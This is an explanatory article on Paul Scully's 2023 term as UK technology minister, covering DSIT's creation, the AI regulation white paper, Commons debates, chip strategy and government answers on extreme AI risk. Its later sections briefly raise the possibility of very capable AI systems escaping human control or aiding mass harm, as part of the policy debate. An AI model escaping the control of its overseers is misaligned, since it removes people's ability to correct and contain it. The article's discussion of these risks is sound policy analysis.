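# Paul Scully as UK technology minister, February to November 2023

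## The post, the department and who decided AI policy

Paul Scully was the UK's Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy for most of 2023, the year in which the British government published a white paper on regulating artificial intelligence and held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A colleague in the House of Lords, not Scully, ran AI policy. A secretary of state oversaw them both, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took up the subject himself. Because a peer cannot answer questions in the House of Commons, Scully often answered MPs' questions about the government's position on AI. His name is therefore on a good deal of the parliamentary record, and anyone using it needs to know how much was his own work.

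According to the government's biography page, *Paul Scully*, he became tech minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) on 27 October 2022, moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) on 7 February 2023, and left on 13 November 2023. Sunak dismissed him in a reshuffle that day, and he also lost the post of Minister for London, which he had held since February 2020. The October 2022 appointment was a step down in rank, since he had spent the previous months as a minister of state in the housing and local government department. In May 2023 he announced that he would pause his ministerial work to seek the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but in June he failed to make the shortlist.

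### A ministry made from parts of two others

Sunak created DSIT on 7 February 2023 as one of four changes to the structure of government. The paper that announced them, *Making Government Deliver for the British People* (2023), describes DSIT as a merger of parts of DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. DCMS supplied the digital and technology teams, and the business department supplied science and research funding.

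The change was made partly because digital policy had grown quickly inside a ministry that otherwise handled museums, sport and broadcasting. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, saw some logic in the old arrangement, because most news and entertainment now arrives electronically, but it also reported a sense that such an economically important subject fitted poorly in one of the less economic ministries. In *New Department for Science Innovation and Technology could see tech better recognised*, the trade association techUK welcomed the change, arguing that DCMS had been small, short of spending power and often split between competing priorities. Many of the people stayed the same, including Michelle Donelan, who had been Scully's secretary of state at DCMS and took charge of DSIT, and Scully himself, who moved with her.

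The new department's founding paper listed a "pro-innovation approach to regulating AI" among its priorities, in the same line as two bills on data and digital markets. The white paper of the same name came seven weeks later, so the direction was already set when DSIT opened.

### What an under-secretary could decide

Scully was a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest of the three main ranks of UK minister, below minister of state and secretary of state. He did not sit in cabinet. Most Acts of Parliament give their powers to "the Secretary of State", and junior ministers use those powers on the secretary of state's behalf. Within a portfolio, an under-secretary can accept or reject officials' advice on matters of detail, take a bill through committee and sign regulations that bring parts of an Act into force. An under-secretary cannot overrule the secretary of state, commit other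 ministries or settle a disputed question of government policy, which goes to the cabinet or one of its committees.

How much an under-secretary decides on any subject therefore depends on whether it is in the portfolio. For 2023 there are good documents on this. UK Parliament's *October 2023 List of Ministerial Responsibilities* (2023) sets out each DSIT minister's duties, and the edition for July 2023, also held by UK Parliament, divides the work in the same way. These are the entries that bear on AI:

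| Minister | Rank and House | Duties that bear on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | Secretary of state, Commons | Overall responsibility for the department; regulation; the research budget |
| George Freeman | Minister of state, Commons | Science and research; regulation of innovation |
| Julia Lopez (John Whittingdale covering her leave) | Minister of state, Commons | Data protection; the data regulator |
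| Paul Scully | Parliamentary under-secretary, Commons | Tech policy; online safety; semiconductors; the review of large-scale computing |
| Viscount Camrose | Parliamentary under-secretary, Lords | Artificial intelligence; the Office for Artificial Intelligence; intellectual property; cyber |

AI does not appear among Scully's duties. The closest item is the review of large-scale computing, which concerned the computers used for scientific research and training AI models.

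The AI duties on the government's web page for Scully's job, *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy)*, must describe the post under his successor, Saqib Bhatti. The page lists helping to deliver the government's AI programme in the Commons, including the AI Safety Institute, but Sunak's government set up that institute in November 2023, the month Scully left. The page may well describe work Scully was already doing informally, but it is not evidence of what his duties were.

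Before DSIT existed, Scully was *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for Tech and the Digital Economy* at DCMS, and the page for that post does list the Office for AI, the unit of officials responsible for AI policy. The page gives a single list for both Scully and Damian Collins, who held the post before him in 2022, so it may not match Scully's own responsibilities exactly. Still, it suggests that the officials working on AI reported to Scully in the winter of 2022–23, while the AI white paper was being prepared. If so, he had more formal responsibility for AI before the white paper came out than after it. It is much harder to establish how he used that responsibility.

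Camrose then took over the subject. The Intellectual Property Office, one of the agencies in his charge, dates his appointment to 7 March 2023, a month after DSIT opened and three weeks before the white paper. He was a hereditary peer with a career in technology consultancy who had been in the Lords for less than a year. He told Fraser, in *Why Britain's AI minister isn't a tech bro*, that the offer came "completely out of the blue". In the same interview he took questions on access to the AI companies' models, China's invitation to the Bletchley Park summit and what the summit should produce, which gives a fair idea of the job.

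On 18 April 2023 Scully told MPs that Donelan, the secretary of state, might "pause in a week or so for her own delivery". The Institute for Government's *Chloe Smith* recounts that Smith, a former work and pensions secretary, returned to the cabinet to cover Donelan's maternity leave. Scully answered to Smith for some weeks, and Donelan was back by the time of the July list. Sunak, as prime minister, had designed the department and chosen its ministers, and he made the summit his own project.

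### Speaking for other ministers

Because Camrose sat in the Lords, Scully represented him in the Commons. He also stood in for other colleagues. Parallel Parliament's *Product Security Regime* (2023), a reprint of his contributions from the official record, includes four examples. On 17 April he closed the debate on a data protection bill, which was Lopez's subject. The next day he replied to a debate on research funding and the EU's Horizon programme, which was Freeman's subject. On 25 April and 2 May he made written ministerial statements to the Commons, one on targets for the Intellectual Property Office and one on the security of internet-connected products. Both repeated what Camrose had told the Lords that day.

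In the statement of 2 May, the "I" in "I have now made commencement regulations" is Camrose. The regulations would bring part of a 2022 Act into force the following April. A search of the Commons record for Scully's name would wrongly credit him with making them. They are also an example of what an under-secretary can do alone, since Camrose held the same rank as Scully.

Written answers need similar care. An MP puts a written question to the secretary of state but cannot choose which minister replies. The department's parliamentary team passes the question to the officials who work on the subject. They draft a reply, often from wording that ministers have already cleared for a speech or an earlier answer. The draft goes through a minister's private office, and the minister approves it, changes it or sends it back. Parliament then publishes the reply under that minister's name. Parallel Parliament's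 *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology Alert Sample* includes a typical later example. In June 2025 the MP Ben Lake asked the secretary of state what "his Department" was doing about a telecare campaign, and Chris Bryant, a more junior minister, answered.

A written answer on AI in Scully's name is strong evidence of DSIT's position on that date and weaker evidence of what Scully thought. He had to approve the answer, and could ask for another draft if he disliked it. But ministers must defend the government's agreed policy whatever their private views, and the officials who drafted the answers on AI took direction from Camrose. Interviews and unscripted replies in debate are better sources for Scully's own views, though he was still speaking as a member of the government.

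### The data bill and the refused loan

Some of his other work involved AI directly. The Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill would have loosened the data law that Britain kept after leaving the European Union. Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection and Digital Information (No. 2) Bill* (2023) records that Lopez opened the debate on 17 April 2023. Scully had to answer MPs' points at the end, including their concern that computers would make important decisions about people with nobody checking them.

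Existing law allowed solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person only on certain grounds. The bill would have permitted many more such decisions and relied on safeguards for the people affected. To explain the safeguards, Scully gave the example of a lender's system that rejects a loan application, with no meaningful human involvement, because it identifies a high risk of fraud or irregularities in the applicant's finances. The applicant should then be able to contest the decision and ask for a person to review it. If the reviewer finds the refusal unwarranted, the lender must re-evaluate the case and issue an appropriate decision.

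The protection in this example comes after the harm and depends on the applicant to object, so it does little for someone who does not realise that a machine made the decision or has no time to argue. It also deals with one case at a time, so a system that wrongly refuses thousands of people will go on doing so unless enough of them complain or somebody looks at the overall pattern.

Scully partly answered MPs' questions about algorithmic bias by saying the government planned a further regulation to let organisations process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, to monitor and correct bias in AI systems. A lender, for example, cannot easily check whether its system treats ethnic groups differently without data on ethnicity, which the law protects especially strictly. Referring to the recent AI white paper, he added that the field was changing and the government needed room to adapt.

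The bill was still before Parliament when Scully left office, and it never became law. It had its second reading in the Lords on 19 December 2023, according to Connected by Data's *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill*, and fell when Parliament closed for the 2024 general election. The new Labour government revived much of it, including the looser rule on automated decisions, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

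Two larger bills also took up his time: the Online Safety Bill, on harmful content, and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill, on the power of the biggest technology firms.

### A billion pounds for chips

Semiconductor policy was Scully's own responsibility. The government published its strategy for the industry in May 2023, with £1 billion to spend over ten years, and he chaired the advisory panel of investors, manufacturers and designers that first met that August.

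Critics said the microchip budget was too small. Computer Weekly's *Paul Scully, minister for technology and the digital economy, DSIT* compared it with €43 billion in the EU up to 2030 and $52.7 billion over five years in the United States. UKTN's *Playing to UK microchip strengths and avoiding a 'subsidy race'* used narrower figures, about $39 billion in American subsidies and €8 billion in European state support, and described a lukewarm reception from parts of the industry. The gap is very large on either set of figures. Britain was offering about £100 million a year, while the American programme came to more than $10 billion a year on Computer Weekly's figure.

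Scully told UKTN that Britain would not enter a "subsidy race" over semiconductors, and that there was no point in trying to become another Taiwan, the world's largest chip manufacturer. The government would spend its money where the country was already strong: chip design, advanced packaging (the assembly of finished chips into working components) and compound semiconductors, which combine two or more elements and are useful for converting power. South Wales has a cluster of firms that make compound semiconductors. Scully told Computer Weekly that the cost of prototypes held small companies back, and pointed to a centre in Leeds where they could build one. A separate scheme, ChipStart, offered £1.3 million to help 12 start-ups.

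This is a reasonable answer to the charge of stinginess, since £1 billion would not have paid for a leading chip factory. But training large AI models takes many advanced processors, and a strategy built on design and specialist materials would leave Britain buying them from abroad. Scully argued for resilient supply chains and a competitive niche, and did not promise self-sufficiency.

### The end of DSIT

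The department lasted a little over three years. On 20 July 2026, Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026) reported that Downing Street, under the new prime minister Andy Burnham, had confirmed the department's abolition. According to the government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, science and innovation joined an enlarged business department, and online safety and telecoms returned to the culture ministry, which regained "digital" in its name. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government.

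Burnham also raised the rank of the job that Camrose once held. Kanishka Narayan, until then a junior minister at DSIT, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). As an MP, he can answer questions about AI in the Commons. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports that he holds the post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

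Dunlop objects to that division, among other things, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government. Dunlop concedes that DSIT struggled at first to influence the rest of Whitehall, which would have been true of Scully's months there. But it could consider AI alongside digital government and other new technologies, and Dunlop thinks Burnham should have backed it instead of paying for another reorganisation just as it was becoming established. The early signs gave this view some support. In September 2026 ministers admitted that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned, as Koopman (2026) reports in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

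## How the AI white paper was meant to work, and how Scully defended it

Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state, wrote the foreword to the AI white paper and presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023. Scully's documented role came afterwards, when he defended the paper in Commons debates and written answers.

A white paper sets out proposals and does not itself change the law. In *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), DSIT proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, data protection and financial services. It would give them common principles and central support, and wait to see whether they needed a new law. Donelan argued in the foreword that legislating too early would put undue burdens on businesses. Companies had also told the government that existing rules were a confusing patchwork, so the scheme was partly meant to make regulation clearer.

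### Principles without a new law

DSIT defined AI by two characteristics that make it hard to regulate, adaptivity and autonomy. AI systems are adaptive because they learn patterns from data and may draw inferences their programmers did not foresee, so their results can be hard to explain. They are autonomous because they can make some decisions without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for those decisions. DSIT did not write a strict legal definition and did not need one, because it was not proposing rules for AI as such. Each regulator could define AI for its own field, while the government watched for definitions that diverged too much.

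For similar reasons, DSIT chose to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology. A chatbot that sorts customers' queries for an online clothes shop carries little risk, while a similar one used in medical diagnosis carries much more. DSIT also did not want to label whole sectors as high-risk, because even in critical infrastructure some AI does low-risk work, such as looking for superficial scratches on machinery. Regulators would also have to consider what people might lose if a useful system went unused.

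The five principles were:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** A system should work reliably and securely throughout its life, and those responsible should keep checking for risks.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation is using AI and, to a degree that depends on the risk, how the system reaches its decisions.
- **Fairness.** A system should not discriminate unfairly, undermine legal rights or create unfair market outcomes.
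- **Accountability and governance.** There should be clear lines of responsibility for a system, from the people who develop it to those who use it.
- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

The last of these was weaker than it sounds. DSIT said its initial approach would "not create new rights or new routes to redress", so people could challenge a decision only where existing law or a company's own procedures let them.

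Regulators would apply the principles with the powers they already had, mostly by publishing guidance. They could decide that a principle required no action in their field, and they would have to choose between principles that conflicted. Testing whether a system is fair, for instance, is hard without sensitive data about the people it is used on.

The government itself would take on the central functions, which included monitoring how well the scheme worked, keeping a register of AI risks across the economy, looking ahead to new developments and finding risks that no regulator covered. Ministers had proposed only a small coordination layer in an earlier version of the plan in 2022, and expanded it after businesses and other respondents asked for more. DSIT expected to deliver a first version of all the functions, and a draft of the risk register, a year or more after the white paper.

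The plan also included a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies work with regulators on a new product before bringing it to market. Scully put the budget at £2 million in a written answer of 30 June 2023, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). DSIT wanted to start with one industry and several regulators. It preferred to offer companies tailored advice first and leave the idea of a safe test environment for later. The scheme was partly modelled on the Financial Conduct Authority's sandbox, which had worked with more than 800 businesses and, by the government's figures, brought them to market about 40% faster on average.

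After a trial period, and "when parliamentary time allows", the government expected to put regulators under a legal duty to have due regard to the principles. A regulator would have had to show that it had taken each principle into account, but it could still have concluded that no action was necessary. The duty would not have directly required companies to do anything new. Some regulators had asked for such a measure because they doubted that they had the legal basis to apply the principles at all. However, DSIT would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary scheme was working.

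### The case of Good AI Recruitment

DSIT illustrated the scheme with an invented company, Good AI Recruitment Limited, whose software shortlists job candidates from their application forms. Such software may discriminate against groups that employers have rarely chosen in the past.

Three public bodies would share responsibility: the Equality and Human Rights Commission for discrimination, the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data, and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate for the conduct of recruitment agencies. The government would encourage them to write joint guidance, with help from others in the field. The guidance might cover what information Good AI Recruitment should provide, how to check its suppliers, how to detect and reduce bias, and how rejected candidates could object. The company would follow the guidance, perhaps alongside published technical standards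 on transparency and bias, and could then run its service responsibly.

DSIT's example ends with everybody having done what the government hoped, but nothing in the scheme obliged the three bodies to produce the guidance. If one of them put more urgent work first, the company would face the same patchwork as before. A large employer might also buy the software and use it in its own personnel department, where an inspectorate for recruitment agencies would have little authority. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, argued in July 2023 that recruitment and employment were among the activities that no regulator monitored comprehensively.

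The gap widens if Good AI Recruitment has built its product on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained. A defect in that model could affect every product built on it, including tools for banks and hospitals. The three employment bodies could question the recruitment firm, but the fault would be in the other company's model. DSIT accepted that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, were unlikely to fall directly within any single regulator's remit, and that it was not yet clear how responsibility should be divided along the supply chain. It nevertheless thought it too soon to regulate foundation models specifically or to change the rules on liability. It raised the idea of monitoring the computing power that developers used in training, possibly with a legal duty to report models above a certain size.

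Under the plan, officials running the central risk function would identify a gap in regulation and suggest a remedy, such as a wider remit for a regulator or a new law. DSIT's example was the self-driving car, because road safety law works by licensing human drivers and regulators could not change that by themselves. Parliament passed an Act for self-driving vehicles in 2024. The scheme could therefore lead to legislation, but only one gap at a time, and only after someone in government had found it and persuaded ministers to act.

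### Darren Jones and the question of legislation

Scully first had to defend the scheme at length on 22 May 2023, in a short debate secured by Darren Jones, the Labour chair of the Commons business and trade committee. Jones agreed that Britain should favour innovation and that regulation had to be nimble, according to Streetguide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023), a reprint of the official record. But he objected to what he took to be the ministers' conclusion, that no new legislation was required and regulators could simply publish guidance. He said most regulators lacked the capacity and expertise. Meanwhile, the government was loosening data protection law. Jones called the approach "not fit for purpose" and wanted Parliament to find a quicker way of making law.

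Scully spent most of his reply listing investments and international meetings, including £2.5 billion of spending on AI since 2014, £900 million for computing and a G7 digital ministers' meeting he had attended in Japan. Near the end, as Parallel Parliament records, he urged Jones to "exercise caution" about saying that the government saw no need for legislation. He said the government was building on existing regulation "at the moment" and would use sandboxes to work out solutions with scientists, companies and academics.

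Scully's correction was fair, because the white paper did leave room for legislation and Jones had described it as more final than it was. Scully was answering something Jones had just said, so the remark is probably closer to his own words than the lists before it. But it did not commit the government to anything, and he did not respond to Jones's point about the capacity of regulators. That was the stronger part of Jones's case, and DSIT had largely conceded it in the white paper, which reported potential gaps in expertise and organisation at many regulators. Scully also did not answer Jones's question about faked videos of politicians before the coming election.

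### "Hurt first, fix later"

The Commons held a general debate on AI on 29 June 2023. Matt Warman, the Conservative former minister who opened it, said it was the first of its kind. The speeches, reprinted in Streetguide's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contain most of the political objections to the white paper.

Dawn Butler, a Labour MP and former computer programmer, thought the government was letting AI "off the leash". She argued that it was already causing harm and that people needed legally binding protection. She described a system for finding potential chief executives that picked only men because of the data it had learned from, a danger similar to the one in DSIT's recruitment example. Warman agreed that AI done badly entrenches discrimination, but he thought the remedy was principles and openness about its use, mostly without new legislation. Butler had at first thought that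 extending existing laws might be enough, but evidence to the Commons science committee changed her mind, and she now wanted a digital bill of rights.

Jo Gideon, a Conservative, raised the case of the Dutch tax authorities, who had used an AI tool to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The tool made mistakes, families faced financial ruin, and the state took thousands of children into custody. When the victims tried to challenge the accusations, officials could not access the algorithm's inputs, so nobody could establish how the decisions had been made. Gideon pointed out that the white paper placed no new obligations on public bodies to be open about their use of AI.

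Labour's front-bench speaker, Alex Davies-Jones, made the same point in almost the same words, describing the government's willingness to test and learn as "hurt first, fix later". She also said the paper was out of date within months of publication, complained that its consultations and road maps would take up to two years, and asked whether ministers had considered regulating foundation models straight away.

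Scully called her speech "word soup". He also rejected Butler's charge, saying that the paper's flexibility "keeps it up to date". He added that industry supported the plans, that the government had engaged with more than 130 organisations on the proposals the year before, and that developers, business users and funders had praised the flexibility.

His point about flexibility has some merit. A broad principle such as fairness still applies when new models are released, while a detailed statute might not. Jones himself had complained in May that the Online Safety Bill showed how slowly Parliament legislates. But principles stay up to date only if somebody keeps applying them to new systems, and the officials meant to check that this was happening had barely started. The government had used its flexibility to postpone a decision on foundation models, which were changing fastest. Scully could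 point only to the coming summit, where countries would discuss the risks of the most advanced systems.

The appeal to industry was weaker. The figure of 130 referred to responses to the 2022 policy paper. The white paper described the respondents as "organisations and individuals", and they included researchers, trade unions, lawyers and regulators as well as companies. DSIT reported strong support for relying on existing regulators, but also requests for more central coordination and more practical detail. Some businesses and regulators thought the government should go beyond voluntary measures. The consultation on the white paper itself had closed only eight days before the debate. Butler and Gideon were worried about people affected by AI decisions, and approval from the companies that make or buy the systems would not resolve that concern. Scully gave no specific answer on transparency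 in public bodies or on redress.

In May, Roberts and colleagues had made a more sympathetic criticism from outside Parliament in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023). They saw strengths in leaving AI to the regulators of each sector, but concluded that the approach would work only if policy changed direction and regulators had stronger powers, more capacity and better coordination. The central functions were meant to improve coordination. Scully did not discuss powers or capacity in either debate, although on 4 July he told an MP, in a written answer reprinted by Parallel Parliament, that the proposals included a statutory duty on regulators "in time". This was firmer than the white paper, in which the government had reserved the right to drop the idea.

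### The late response and the missing bill

DSIT had promised to respond to the consultation within six months of publishing the white paper, which meant by the end of September 2023. On 30 June Scully said only that a response would come "in due course". Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2023) records that Chloe Smith, who was covering for Donelan, told MPs on 19 July that the government would return with proposals "in the autumn". On 13 November, the day Scully lost his job, DSIT promised the response "later this year" in an answer published in his name and reprinted by Parallel Parliament. DSIT explained that the government wanted to take account of the Bletchley Park summit at the start of the month. It also reported that it had set up its central AI risk function, so some of the scheme was going ahead in the meantime.

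The delay mattered because the government had to fit the due regard duty into its programme of bills. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science committee, had been broadly positive about the white paper in the June debate, but warned that there was little time to regulate. In July he asked Smith to bring in the duty during the next session of Parliament, since the coming King's Speech would be the last opportunity until 2025. She replied that she could not commit to the contents of the speech.

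The King's Speech of 7 November contained no such bill. Two days later, Donelan reported to the Commons on the summit. Clark told her that the promised legislation was missing, while the United States had issued an extensive executive order and the European Union was finishing its AI Act. He feared that other countries would set the rules. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), Donelan answered that "we will eventually have to legislate", but that the government should not rush because it first had to understand the risks properly. A few minutes earlier, she had told Labour's Matt Rodda that a bill would take about a year and that the next AI models would be out within six months.

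Her argument was reasonable against writing detailed rules for the most advanced models, but Clark was asking only for a duty on regulators to have due regard to principles the government had already chosen. He pressed the point when Donelan appeared before his committee on 13 December, asking how a one-clause bill would stifle innovation. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she began by saying that regulators have to obey the law anyway and that the white paper had tried to make their work more consistent. Neither point shows what innovation the clause would have prevented.

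The government published its response on 6 February 2024, more than four months late and nearly three months after Scully had left. It kept the five principles and its reliance on existing regulators, and again put off the due regard duty. It offered £10 million to improve regulators' expertise in AI and asked the main ones to publish their plans by the end of April. This partly met the objection about capacity that Jones had put to Scully the previous May. Ministers also accepted that developers of the most capable general-purpose models would probably need binding rules eventually, but set no date for them.

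Labour won the general election that July after promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but a year later it had not introduced a bill. Chris Bryant, a DSIT minister, told MPs in June 2025 that they would see legislative proposals as soon as the government had some, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a written answer the following week, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the science minister, Lord Vallance, said the government was "looking at the case for legislation" and would consult later that year. As Sir Patrick Vallance, he had led the 2023 review that recommended the sandbox and warned against regulating AI too early.

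In October 2025 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, revived the sandbox idea. She proposed an AI Growth Lab where companies could test products in real conditions with some rules temporarily relaxed, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government unveils AI regulation blueprint to spur innovation across the economy* (2025). Her proposal went further than the tailored advice DSIT had preferred in 2023. Parliament had still passed no general AI law when Kendall announced the plan, and Britain probably has none in December 2026.

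## What was said in Scully's name about extreme AI risk

Most parliamentary objections to the AI white paper concerned existing harms, such as biased recruitment software. MPs also asked about extreme risk, the possibility that a very capable AI system could escape human control or help someone kill large numbers of people. Scully touched on this in a few speeches, and DSIT answered several written questions about it in his name. Officials drafted those answers, so the speeches are a better guide to his own opinions.

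Before the white paper was published, an MP asked what assessment DSIT had made of the safety of "human-level machine learning systems". In a written answer of 20 February, which Streetguide reprints, DSIT gave no assessment but said regulation should focus on "real risks arising from the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It added that the government would look for ways to monitor both immediate and long-term risks.

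### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* was an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

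An MP asked DSIT to respond to the letter. Its written answer of 17 April began by saying that there were questions about whether some signatures were real, and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had "apparently raised concerns". DSIT also said that the letter was not expressly aimed at the UK or any other government.

The point about signatures was accurate but out of date. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, the institute had already admitted that people maliciously added false names after the letter leaked. It said it had improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine. The researchers' complaint was more serious. DSIT was presumably thinking of Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose paper on the dangers of large language models is the first work cited in the letter. They objected that the letter dwelt on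 hypothetical dangers and neglected people whom AI was already harming. DSIT mentioned these concerns but did not explain them.

It was also misleading to suggest that the letter had little to do with governments. The institute first asked the laboratories to pause, but if they did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". It called for new regulators dedicated to AI, and for oversight of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power.

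DSIT said its planned central risk function was "aligned with the calls to action" in the letter. This was partly right, but the white paper left AI to existing regulators and only raised the idea of monitoring computing power. DSIT never said whether the government supported a pause, which was the letter's main request.

### The "Terminator" speech

By May, the government was under pressure from critics who thought it was too relaxed. Russell told The Times that ministers favoured a light touch even though civil servants had warned of an existential threat, according to LBC's *AI pioneer warns Government offering little defence against threat of technology* (2023). On 22 May, Scully told the Commons that AI could make the British economy 10.3%, or £232 billion, larger in 2030, as Streetguide records. He then agreed that it was "absolutely right to look at the risks".

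On 30 May several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Other experts disagreed. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI at Sheffield, said there was no existential threat "or any evidence for one", in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. Sharkey was more worried about inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews.

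Matt Clifford, Sunak's adviser on AI, also warned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans" (*Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons*, The Irish Times, 5 June 2023).

Scully gave his speech the next day, 6 June, according to techUK's event page, *Tech Policy Leadership Conference 2023* (2023). He told the conference that there were dystopian and utopian views of AI, and that "both can be possible". According to BBC News' *Technology minister urges caution on AI 'Terminator' warnings*, he went on to say that people who talked only about the end of humanity in some "rogue, Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good that AI was already doing. His examples were mapping proteins for medical research and helping with climate change.

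Scully said "only", so he was objecting to the balance of the debate, not denying the risk. But the comparison with a film about killer robots made the worry sound sillier than it was. The heads of the leading AI companies had publicly endorsed that worry a week earlier.

Some people who shared Scully's dislike of the rhetoric wanted much stricter rules than he did. Lucy Powell, Labour's shadow culture secretary, told BBC News that there was "a level of hysteria" in the debate, but she wanted the government to license AI much like medicines or nuclear power. Labour was also calling the government's strategy out of date, although The Spectator's *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* (2023) criticised Powell's grasp of the subject in a radio interview that day. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, spoke at the same Microsoft-sponsored conference as Scully. He said Microsoft would not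 join "the fear parade" and that people should concentrate more on current problems, but also that the most powerful models might need a safety licence before anyone could use them.

Marc Warner, who ran Faculty AI and sat on the government's AI Council, had signed the extinction statement. In BBC News' *Powerful artificial intelligence ban possible, government adviser warns*, he distinguished narrow AI, built for particular tasks such as finding cancers in medical images, from AGI, which would match or exceed people at essentially every task. He thought existing kinds of regulation could deal with narrow AI. He wanted strong limits on computing power for AGI, and could imagine governments eventually banning systems above a certain size. Warner compared the complaint that AGI distracted from present harms to asking whether cars or aeroplanes should be safe, and said he wanted both.

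### AGI, consciousness and national security

On 14 June DSIT answered a written question about the risks of emerging AI. It described the white paper, its work with other countries, its plans to look out for new risks and its intention to hear all viewpoints, but did not say how serious it thought the risks were. Six days later it answered a question about artificial consciousness with nearly the same paragraphs. Officials had evidently reused the earlier draft, because both texts, as Streetguide reprints them, contain the same slip, "the anticipation assessment of emerging risks".

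A written answer on 20 June included one new paragraph, the most sceptical passage about advanced AI published in Scully's name. The MP had asked whether DSIT was monitoring or regulating artificial consciousness, meaning machines that have experiences of their own. DSIT said it was important to distinguish existing AI from both artificial consciousness and AGI. It said that experts disagreed about whether AGI was feasible and when it might arrive, and that people had argued that AGI and artificial consciousness were theoretically possible, but "many researchers disagree".

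DSIT was right that experts were divided. The Future of Life Institute itself had called AGI a polarising issue among AI scientists. But DSIT's paragraph is muddled. The MP had not mentioned AGI, which concerns what a system can do, not whether it feels anything. A system could be very dangerous without being conscious. DSIT also named no researchers. Many people who expected AGI to take decades, or who, like Sharkey, saw no threat to humanity, would not have said AGI was impossible even in theory.

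DSIT took a quite different tone on 26 June, when it answered a written question about how it was scrutinising AI companies. It began with an estimate that foundation models would add $7 trillion to global growth over ten years, then said that they "could also pose significant national security and safety risks". It listed the white paper, the central risk function, the Taskforce and the coming summit. Streetguide's text of the answer mentions no power to inspect companies or demand information from them, so DSIT described its preparations for understanding the technology more than any scrutiny of the firms.

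### Large training runs

On 4 July Sunak gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. When Greg Clark asked him about the biggest danger of AI, Sunak listed disruption to society and the economy, misuse, and models that could act in the real world through other tools. He ended with "capability overhangs", abilities in a model that nobody yet understands, and said these shaded into existential risk. His answer was more specific than anything DSIT had published in Scully's name.

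He also listed measures the government might take, including "the reporting and licensing of large training runs". A training run is the computation that produces a model, and its size is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. A reporting rule would require a company to tell the government about a very large run, while a licensing rule would require it to get permission, which the government could refuse. Sunak thought ministers could probably do "lots of this without legislation". When Clark pointed out that the companies themselves were calling for legislation, Sunak replied that the first steps might only require access to their models for safety tests, which some companies had already promised. The exchange is in the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2023).

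An MP then asked DSIT what steps it was taking to implement reporting and licensing. In its written answer of 20 July, DSIT committed to neither. According to Streetguide, the government was still analysing possible safeguards, which "could include" both measures, and wanted to evaluate any proposal rigorously first. It said it would give an update in its response to the white paper consultation later that year.

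DSIT's answer repeated the prime minister's position fairly accurately. The MP's wording assumed a decision that Sunak had not made. But the answer does not show that anyone had started work on a reporting rule, which would have been the easier of the two to introduce.

### Benefits now and uncertain dangers

The overall argument across the speeches and answers is that AI is already useful and experts disagree about whether it could become catastrophically dangerous, so the government should watch developments and adapt its rules if necessary.

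There is a good case for waiting to regulate AI. Delays in medical research lead to deaths, even though nobody can name the patients who would have been saved. Rules written in 2023 for systems that did not yet exist might have addressed the wrong dangers, and an expensive licence might have protected the largest companies from competition. Waiting is also useful if the government can learn more before it has to act. Many people in the industry agreed with Scully's tone. In October 2023 BCS, the chartered institute for IT, said more than 1,300 technologists and leaders had signed its letter calling AI a force for good and not an existential threat.

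However, the present benefits of AI do not determine how much to prepare for a severe risk. Suppose, for illustration, that there were a 1% chance of an AI-assisted disaster that would kill ten million people, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. Reducing that number would be worth a lot of effort however many lives AI saved in hospitals, unless the precautions interfered with the medical work.

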